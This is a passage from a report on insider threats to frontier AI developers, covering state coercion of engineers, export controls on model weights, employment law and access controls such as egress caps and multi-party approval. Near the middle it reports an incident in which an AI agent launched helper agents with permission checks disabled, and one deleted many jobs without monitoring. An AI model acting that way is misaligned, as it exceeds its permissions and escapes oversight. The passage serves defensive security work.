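In most documented cases of states targeting engineers, they have offered favors. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, used an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing to cultivate a GE Aviation engineer, and paid the engineer's expenses. Saudi officials allegedly paid Twitter employees for help. There is no well-known public case of a state coercing a researcher at an American AI developer into handing over secrets, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because both a frightened engineer and the employer would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

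### China's limits on its own researchers' travel

China has begun to control the travel of its leading AI researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. China already had similar rules for nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state-owned companies.

China's new exit rules took effect on September 15. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people considered a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, stresses that the rule requires prior approval and is not a complete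 ban. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected the list to grow, but it was unclear whether the family rule covered everyone on it.

The officials seem to worry about losing technology and the people who understand it. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying the Bloomberg report, those fears grew after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious young researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

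These measures could affect American developers too. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, relayed by the Thai site RYT9 (2026), reported that the September rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign private companies. Nobody yet knew how officials would enforce them. In principle, officials could stop a Chinese citizen who works at OpenAI from leaving China after a visit to Shanghai. The reports don't describe this happening to anyone, but such an engineer could reasonably worry about it.

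### Deemed exports

US law deals with foreign staff mainly through export controls. When an employer gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the Export Administration Regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

The regulations call sharing technology a "release," which occurs when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. Explaining a controlled process at a whiteboard is a release, while walking a visitor past a closed server cabinet is not, because the visitor learns nothing about the technology. Knowingly giving someone a password that unlocks controlled technology can also require a license.

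Whether a particular release needs a license depends on the person, the country and the technology. U.S. citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the relevant country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Published information and basic research intended for publication are exempt, which generally covers conference papers and models whose weights anyone can download. Much of the remaining AI code and know-how isn't on the government's list of specially controlled technology, so it needs a license only in special circumstances, such as use by a foreign military-intelligence agency.

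Suppose that Liang, an engineer with Chinese citizenship, works for an American AI developer on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers. When the company petitioned for the visa, it had to state whether it would need an export license to share its technology with her.

In Liang's first week, a colleague explains a published paper to her, which needs no license. The colleague then shows her unpublished training code. This counts as a release to China, but the code isn't on the control list, so it probably needs no license either. On Friday a chip supplier sends the team documents on a controlled manufacturing process. Liang can't read them until the government grants a license, which may take months, so her manager gives the task to someone else.

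If Liang had become a Canadian citizen after leaving China, giving her the same documents would count as an export to Canada, which usually needs no license. If she had a green card, she wouldn't count as a foreign person, and the company could give her the documents immediately. In all three cases, her parents would live in Chengdu, and a Chinese official could threaten them just as easily. The rule depends on Liang's citizenship and immigration status, which are a poor measure of the pressure she might face.

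### US controls on model weights since 2025

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the rule as a licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry for weights, 4E091, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

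Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

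Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for every customer. It understood that the government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

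Anthropic's statement refers to "any foreign national", while Mayer Brown uses the regulations' narrower term, "foreign person". The difference would matter to an employee with a green card, who is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person under the export rules.

The order also relied on an unusual interpretation of "export". Mayer Brown points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the government had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, was not an export. Someone querying Fable 5 receives neither. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

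Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could make a deemed export without noticing if an internal tool automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A group of security executives told the government that the ban could help adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

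On June 26 the department lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for some trusted outside organizations and their foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

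The older rule for model weights ended in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and says that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new regulation, in effect since November 19, removes entry 4E091. Most of the regulation tightens controls on chips and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers.

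As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry specifically for model weights, and an American developer generally needs no export license to let a foreign engineer work with them. That could change in an afternoon, as it did in June. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A careful developer would want to be able to suspend foreign employees' access to one model without shutting it down for everyone.

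### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. On this point the draft is narrower than the American letter to Anthropic, which treated remote use as an export.

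The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

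The draft covers technology, but it could affect the same people as the September exit rules, because an engineer who leaves a Chinese laboratory for an American one takes along knowledge of its technology. If China applies both strictly, American developers may find it harder to hire experienced researchers from Chinese companies. Those they do hire could face legal trouble over what they learned in their old jobs when they visit home.

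### What discrimination law allows

An American employer that hires only citizens as a security precaution will often break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting or dismissing people because of their citizenship status, but it protects only certain groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. Title VII protects everyone who works in the United States, whatever their visa.

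| Engineer's status | Can sharing controlled technology be a deemed export? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination? | Protected from national-origin discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Green-card holder | No | Usually, though it can lapse if the person delays applying for citizenship | Yes |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | No | Yes | Yes |
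| Worker on an H-1B visa | Yes | No | Yes |

Export rules and the law against citizenship discrimination mostly distinguish between the same groups of workers. Employers who get into legal trouble have usually assumed that anyone who isn't a citizen needs an export license to access controlled technology.

The Justice Department has pursued several employers over how they applied export rules to their staff and job applicants. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid a $132,000 penalty after it restricted a project involving controlled documents to US citizens. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that wrongly excluded some protected workers. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023. It had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and made new employees with green cards show a valid foreign passport, which the law didn't require.

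In 2023 the Justice Department brought its largest case of this kind, suing SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying and refusing to hire them because of their status. SpaceX had wrongly said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The company denied discriminating, and a federal judge in Texas paused the case over a constitutional question about the department's in-house judges. The department dropped the suit in February 2025. This may mean that the current administration is less interested in such cases, but the statute hasn't changed, and a later administration could enforce it.

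The fines are tiny compared with an AI developer's budget, so they alone would not stop a company that believed nationality limits were essential. Private lawsuits could cost more. Some courts let visa holders sue under section 1981, an older civil-rights law, even though the immigration statute's ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect them.

Both main statutes make exceptions for security rules that the government imposes. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic could probably defend keeping foreign persons away from the two models by arguing that the law required it. A developer that decided on its own to keep Chinese-born staff away from its weights would have no such defense. A policy that excluded Chinese *citizens* but not French or Indian ones would also be risky, since a court could easily treat it as national-origin discrimination.

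Employers can still collect the information they need. After making an offer, a cautious company asks every new hire for controlled work whether they are a US citizen, green-card holder, refugee or person with asylum. It asks for a country only if the answer is no. It also keeps the answers separate from the form that proves a right to work, which General Motors failed to do.

### The record of the China Initiative

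The United States has already tried focusing enforcement on one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit, and ended it in February 2022.

Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *MIT Technology Review*, built a database of 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction figure was low partly because some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts.

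Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese grants or positions. Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard, was convicted of lying about the Thousand Talents Plan, but the government didn't accuse him of giving China any secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. An investigator in Hu's case admitted passing on false information, as an investigator had in Wen Ho Lee's case.

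Supporters can fairly say that the threat was real, since the campaign included the case against Yanjun Xu, an intelligence officer, and Xiaorong You's theft did serious damage. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the campaign, said he had found no evidence that bias drove its decisions. He ended it anyway, partly because grouping the cases under one country's name had made people think that the department held anyone with ties to China to a different standard.

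That perception also had effects. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but losing even a much smaller share would seriously hurt a field that relies so heavily on them. A scientist who leaves because of a security campaign may also take to China the knowledge that the campaign was meant to protect.

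### Nationality limits or measures for everyone

The argument for restricting access by nationality is that some staff are more exposed to coercion than others. If one government is the most likely to steal model weights, and it can threaten only people whose families it can reach, then keeping those people away from the weights removes some of its opportunities. The restriction is also cheap and quick to apply, and it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

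In the company imagined earlier, 10 of 5,000 employees will one day steal something serious. Suppose that 500 employees are citizens of a rival state and that they include five of the 10 thieves. This assumption is very pessimistic, since it makes them nine times as likely to steal as their colleagues. Even so, banning all 500 would exclude 495 honest people to stop five thieves, and the other five thieves would keep their access.

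A ban on foreign nationals might not stop many spies. A foreign service that can't use its own citizens can recruit someone else, and most Americans in Herbig's post-1990 group volunteered to spy. A former citizen may still be open to coercion through relatives at home. Managers who think the ban has dealt with the problem may also pay less attention to everyone else, much as the FBI kept looking in the CIA for a spy who worked at the FBI.

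Limits on what any single employee can copy would work against all 10 thieves, whatever their nationality and whether they acted from greed or fear. Such limits cost more and slow down people who pose no danger. They are also imperfect, and if a developer hasn't built them yet, a nationality rule could offer some protection in the meantime. That seems the strongest argument for a nationality rule, but it only supports a temporary one at a company that is behind on its security.

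Just Security favors vetting people by risk instead of excluding foreigners. This would mean looking at individual circumstances, such as an undisclosed payment from a foreign institute or a close relative whom a hostile government has recently questioned. A native-born American with a spouse from Moscow might raise more concern than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver. The company has to ask everyone in the same job the same questions, because asking only Chinese-born staff about their relatives would be discrimination.

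### Protecting staff from pressure

An engineer under threat is a victim as well as a risk, and is more likely to report the threat if the company treats them as a victim. An H-1B worker who loses a job usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States. An engineer on this visa may reasonably fear that reporting a threat will lead to losing their job and being deported to the country whose government made the threat.

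Companies therefore need to promise staff what will happen after a confidential report. A company could have a small team outside the engineer's chain of command receive reports, limit who else sees them, and guarantee that nobody loses pay or visa sponsorship for making one in good faith. It might still have to suspend the engineer's access to the weights for a while, but this need not feel like a punishment if the company explains it in advance and finds the engineer other worthwhile work. The company should also say when it would have to tell the FBI, so that the engineer can decide what to disclose.

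Some developers now hire people who know how foreign intelligence services operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and quotes the chief executive of Strider, a security company, saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. Former intelligence officers can recognize an approach that a researcher would take for an ordinary conference invitation. But a Chinese engineer may hesitate to confide in a former CIA officer, so someone else, such as a lawyer or counselor, should probably hear reports first.

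Travel is easier to prepare for. The company can lend the engineer a laptop and phone with no internal files on them, have the engineer leave the usual devices and hardware keys at home, and suspend the engineer's access for the length of the trip. If an official demands a login, it won't work, and the engineer can truthfully say that nobody abroad can restore it. After the trip, security staff should inspect or wipe the devices before anyone connects them to the company's network.

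These precautions protect files and accounts, but not what the engineer remembers. Staff who know a valuable training method may want a briefing on how to handle questions about their work, an agreed time to call a colleague each day, and the number of a lawyer in the country they are visiting. The same rules should apply to anyone visiting a high-risk country, including an American executive on holiday, for fairness and because officials there can question any visitor.

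Families are the hardest to help, because a company in San Francisco can't guard an employee's parents in Tehran or Chengdu. It can pay for an immigration lawyer, help relatives who are able and willing to leave, and put the employee in touch with the FBI, which takes reports of foreign governments threatening people in the United States. It can also sponsor staff for green cards early, so that a consulate's refusal to renew a passport does less damage. Publicity sometimes makes officials back off and sometimes makes things worse for the relatives, so the family should decide whether to go public.

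Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these steps work at AI developers. Most of them are cheap, though, and they would help an honest employee even if no foreign intelligence service ever made contact.

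## Limiting who can reach model weights and secrets

The usual way to limit what any one employee can copy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their current task needs. Just-in-time access adds a time limit. People request access when they need it, state a purpose, and lose access automatically when the time is up.

Staff at an AI developer routinely use model weights, but RAND points out that most uses don't require anyone to read the whole file. A company can therefore let staff use a model through an interface that doesn't allow them to copy the weights.

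### One request for access

A hypothetical researcher, Osei, wants to know whether an unreleased model gives more accurate answers about toxic chemicals than the previous one. She needs to send the unreleased model questions and read its answers.

Osei signs in from a company laptop with a hardware key, a small physical device, so a thief with only her password could not get in. She names the model, explains the test and asks for four hours of access. A colleague approves the request, and her account gets permission to send questions to that one model. A server that holds the weights computes the answers and sends back only text. Her permission does not let her open the weights file. A log records her name, the model, the reason and the times. The permission expires automatically after four hours.

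In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described a similar procedure for access to the weights themselves. An employee must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic said that by February 2026, people using privileged cloud accounts also had to sign in again every hour, and its systems rejected sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials were valid.

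Expiring permissions mainly hinder outsiders. Someone who steals Osei's laptop at midnight will probably find no permission in force, but a dishonest Osei could file another request. The interface restricts her more, because an approved request still doesn't give her the file. She could still misuse the model or train an imitation on its saved answers. According to a security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts such copying as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator's model much better at high-risk tasks such as hacking. A cap on the number of questions per account would slow the copying.

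### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that *N* people have access to the weights, and that each has a probability *p* of becoming compromised in a given year, whether through a bribe, a threat, a grievance or a stolen account. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, then:

Chance that at least one person is compromised = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 63% for 1,000 people and 5% for 50. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* at an AI developer.

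The independence assumption is also doubtful. Colleagues share friends and beliefs, and one fake login page can fool several of them. If compromises cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the chance of several at once is higher. That would weaken any rule that relies on a second employee's approval.

A smaller group might also attract more effort per person. Attackers would have to make each of the 50 people about 20 times as likely to be compromised, a chance of roughly 2% a year, to bring the group's overall risk back up to 63%. A state that knew all 50 names might manage this, so the company should keep the list private.

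A count of who can reach model weights and secrets should include automated accounts. Programs that move files or start training runs often have their own logins, and anyone who controls such a program can use its access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The report doesn't give the numbers, so outsiders can't estimate how much the risk fell.

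### Capping how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second and 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second.

| What leaves the network | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
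|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of model weights | 93 days | 13 minutes |
| 50,000 lines of code (about 2 megabytes) | 16 seconds | Under a hundredth of a second |
| A two-page note on a training method (about 5 kilobytes) | Under a tenth of a second | Almost no time |

A slow outbound connection gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data rates preliminary, and hoped eventually to set them so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Building the limits had also forced the company to work out where its data was going. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

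A thief can shorten the times in the table. Storing a model's weights less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and the smaller file would take 23 days to send instead of 93. A thief with several routes out could use them all, so the cap has to cover their combined traffic. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, as Aldrich Ames carried out bags of paper.

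The cap must also leave room for legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues assume the weights are much larger than anything else that has to leave, which is more realistic for a research cluster than for a popular chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is answering a million people at once, at 50 tokens per second each and about four bytes per token. The answers alone require 1.6 gigabits per second, and a cap set at that rate would let a terabyte out in 83 minutes. If the service were spread over 100 sites, each with its own cap, stealing a terabyte from any one site would take nearly six days, but the company would have 100 copies of the weights to guard. The company could also reduce the traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending each answer.

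A cap low enough to protect a short algorithmic secret, such as the two-page note in the table, would also stop nearly all useful work, and a researcher could memorize the note anyway.

### Compartments

To protect short secrets, a developer has to limit who learns them. But researchers trying to improve a model and engineers making it run faster both need to know its architecture. The most useful people often need to know several secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

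Weights are easier to confine. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, containing a set of "Weight Enclaves". These would hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, fine-tuning, answering questions or studying a model's internals. Each enclave would occupy a single building and have no network link to any other enclave. Transfers above the egress limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

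Most researchers would work outside the enclaves, where they could try out new code fairly freely. Code could enter an enclave only after being tested and cryptographically signed. To steal the weights, a dishonest researcher would therefore have to get a malicious program through testing and then send the weights out through a very slow connection. The people who test and sign code would have more power, so the company would need to watch them more closely.

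In the latest public example of a compartment, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to mathematical findings. Their joint statement of December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

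The companies didn't disclose how many employees still have access. The number matters because someone who understands such a finding could probably explain it in a conversation. Restricting the documents also isn't enough if an employee can ask the same model to find the weakness again. The companies seem to recognize this, since they are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

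Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and secrecy will only delay them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to use the delay to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. An administrator who controls the computer may then be able to read the file from memory. Confidential computing uses features built into the chip to prevent this.

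The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. The chip uses this key to sign a record of its identity and the software it is running, a step called attestation. A separate system checks the record and releases the key for decrypting the weights only if the software is on an approved list. The chip blocks the rest of the computer from the relevant memory before it decrypts anything and encrypts the results before they leave the chip.

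This could protect weights from people who need to control the machines but do not need to read the model, such as system administrators and a cloud company's technicians. It would not stop an employee who could add a weight-copying program to the approved list.

Current chips also fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends partly on a separate processor in the same computer. Chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks, so they don't cover a technician who opens the machine. And a thief might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Allowing only large blocks of computation that someone has checked in advance might prevent this, but it would make the software more complicated.

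Hardware features take years to develop, and a developer can't add them after buying the chips. Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has published the most detail. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to improve security, partly because it considered its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It removed standing access and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so staff must deliberately allow each connection.

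Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed ten controls on weights, including egress limits, a second person's approval and a ban on writing weights to storage outside the company's control. The August report also listed ten, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but outsiders then cannot judge how well the controls work.

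Anthropic's security standard leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. The February report defines them as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Kessler, the fictional engineer who ran the storage system for weights, would count as sophisticated even if the theft was clumsy. The standard therefore covers only employees who have no authorized route to those systems. Taking away someone's access brings that person within the standard's scope, which makes least privilege more valuable than its place in a list of ten controls suggests.

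Less is public about OpenAI, and most of it comes from a July 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to that report, OpenAI limited knowledge of sensitive projects under a policy called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been formally admitted to it. OpenAI also reportedly kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. It reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a competing model in January 2025.

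### What the limits cost

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during the 2026 effort, and paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the company's conditions for returning to their usual work.

Stricter isolation would disrupt development more. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves. When a training run fails, an engineer normally opens a session on the machine, inspects a few values, changes a line and tries again. Under the ban, the engineer would have to write a diagnostic program, wait for it to be tested and signed, and run it, and might then find that it had measured the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible,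 because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data.

Anthropic was skeptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though the public roadmap gives no figure. It still planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. These are probably easier to isolate than research systems because their software changes less often.

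Smaller delays add up too. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day and wait ten minutes for each, they spend about 67 hours a day waiting, or about eight working days. Managers can reduce the delay by approving routine requests automatically or granting longer permissions, but both weaken the control. Separating teams also affects research culture, since people can't build on work they don't know about.

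When access controls slow staff down, they ask for exceptions. An engineer fixing an urgent fault gets permanent access, or a team with a deadline gets permission to skip a check, and nobody revokes it afterwards. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work it still had to do. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied public descriptions of developers' controls and found that they name the access controls but not who writes the rules behind them. The reviews in those descriptions assess one change at a time, so many reasonable exceptions could together leave a system exposed without any reviewer making an obvious mistake. Developers may have someone who tracks how many exceptions have accumulated, but the public record doesn't identify anyone.

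The August risk report describes an accident of this kind, according to ai.rud.is. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had removed, the agent started helper agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff learned of the helpers only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks it was a mistake but can't confirm it because it has no monitoring record.

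Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers. A more general remedy is to give each exception, like Osei's request, a stated reason, a named person responsible and an expiry date. Someone would then have to justify the exception again to keep it past that date, and the company would at least know how many exceptions it had.

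## Requiring two or more people to approve sensitive actions

Even after a developer reduces the number of people who can access its model weights, anyone who still has access could do serious harm alone. Multi-party authorization technically blocks an action until two or more people approve it. A dishonest employee then needs approval from an accomplice or a careless colleague.

### Nuclear weapons and the NSA

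The best-known version of the rule protects nuclear weapons. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent "a lone individual" from doing anything wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. In missile silos, the crew has to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Both people must also understand the task, because a witness who can't follow the work won't notice a wrong step.

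The NSA adopted a two-person rule in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leak. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Schneier, relays the announcement by Keith Alexander, then the agency's director. Administrators could now open or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would be kept locked, with entry only for teams of two. Alexander said the change would take time because the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

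Three years later the NSA had only partly applied the rule to its data centers, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three, so someone already inside the room could have opened a machine without further checks. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access.

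Watching a colleague work is expensive. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs.

### How software enforces joint approval

Software lets the second person spend a few minutes reviewing a request instead of standing beside a colleague all day. Suppose an engineer named Marsh needs to copy a model's weights to a new data center. Marsh submits a request that states the file's hash, the destination and the reason. The software assigns a reviewer, who checks these details against the company's plans and signs the request with a hardware key. The signature covers the exact request, so it becomes invalid if Marsh later changes the destination. The storage system checks the signature, makes the copy itself, and logs the request, both names and the result.

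Marsh never gets general permission to copy files. Many approval systems, by contrast, control only the start of a session, so a reviewer who approves four hours of access to the weights cannot control what happens during that time.

The best-documented example of enforced approval is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. Borg is the system that runs Google's software across its data centers. According to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), Google was still using Binary Authorization to enforce approval on Borg in November 2025.

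An engineer other than the author must approve each code change. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a record of the code it used. When someone tries to launch the program, Borg, Google's system for running programs, checks the record against the rules for that service. If the program fails the check, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person has permission to launch programs. Launch settings go through the same review, so an engineer can't get harmless code approved and then run it with dangerous settings. Another check runs at least once a day to find programs already running that break the current rules.

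Google concedes that it often can't review outside code as thoroughly as its own. It also makes an exception for iterative machine-learning development, in which engineers change and rerun code many times a day. Google says other controls compensate but doesn't describe them. This is a large gap for an AI developer because so much of its sensitive work is of this kind.

### Splitting a key among several people

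Another method is to encrypt the weights and split the key. In *m*-of-*n* key sharing, *n* people each hold a share, and any *m* of them can together recover the key, but fewer can't. Thiergart and colleagues would accept either split keys or approval software to enforce joint approval at SL5.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 scheme, suppose the secret is 7. The computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off its height at *x* = 0, which is 7. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point can start at any height. To require *m* people, the computer uses a polynomial with *m* − 1 random coefficients:

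*f*(*x*) = secret + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that fewer than *m* shares reveal nothing about the secret.

The choice of *m* and *n* trades the risk of theft against the risk of lockout. Suppose each holder is unreachable 10% of the time and has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

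| Scheme | Too few holders are reachable | Enough holders are dishonest to steal the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

The 3-of-5 scheme does better on both counts, at the price of interrupting three people each time.

If several people each hold a share of a key, an administrator can't bypass them by editing a list of approvers, because nobody has the whole key. But once the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on some machine, and anyone who copies it can use it without them. The holders should therefore combine their shares inside a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it.

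### Which actions need a second person

Requiring a second person to approve every action would slow research too much. The requirement is best suited to actions that are hard to reverse, affect many people at once or hide other actions.

| Action | What one person could do alone | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Steal a model permanently | The exact file, destination and reason |
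| Changing a production prompt | Alter the product for every user | The full wording of the change |
| Altering access rules | Give an accomplice lasting access | Who gains access, to what and until when |
| Disabling logs | Hide any of the other actions | Whether another log covers the gap |

Thiergart and colleagues emphasize operations involving the most capable models and the keys that protect them. They would require at least one approver for any operation on weights to be a SenL-5 custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee in their scheme.

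Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such requirements. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule that a second person must approve access to weights, and extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that hold weights or security systems. Engineers must sign each change cryptographically, and particular teams own the most critical parts of the code. Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must also require multi-party code review.

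OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. Maginative's earlier summary, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, says OpenAI also required this approval for infrastructure changes.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and none includes how often reviewers refuse a request. A refusal rate near zero could mean that staff ask only for what they need, or that reviewers approve requests without reading them.

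### How often a bad request gets through

Suppose that *n* people are eligible to review a malicious request, that *k* of them are accomplices, and that an honest reviewer has a probability *c* of approving it carelessly. If the software picks one reviewer at random, then:

Chance that the request gets through = *k*/*n* + (1 − *k*/*n*)*c*

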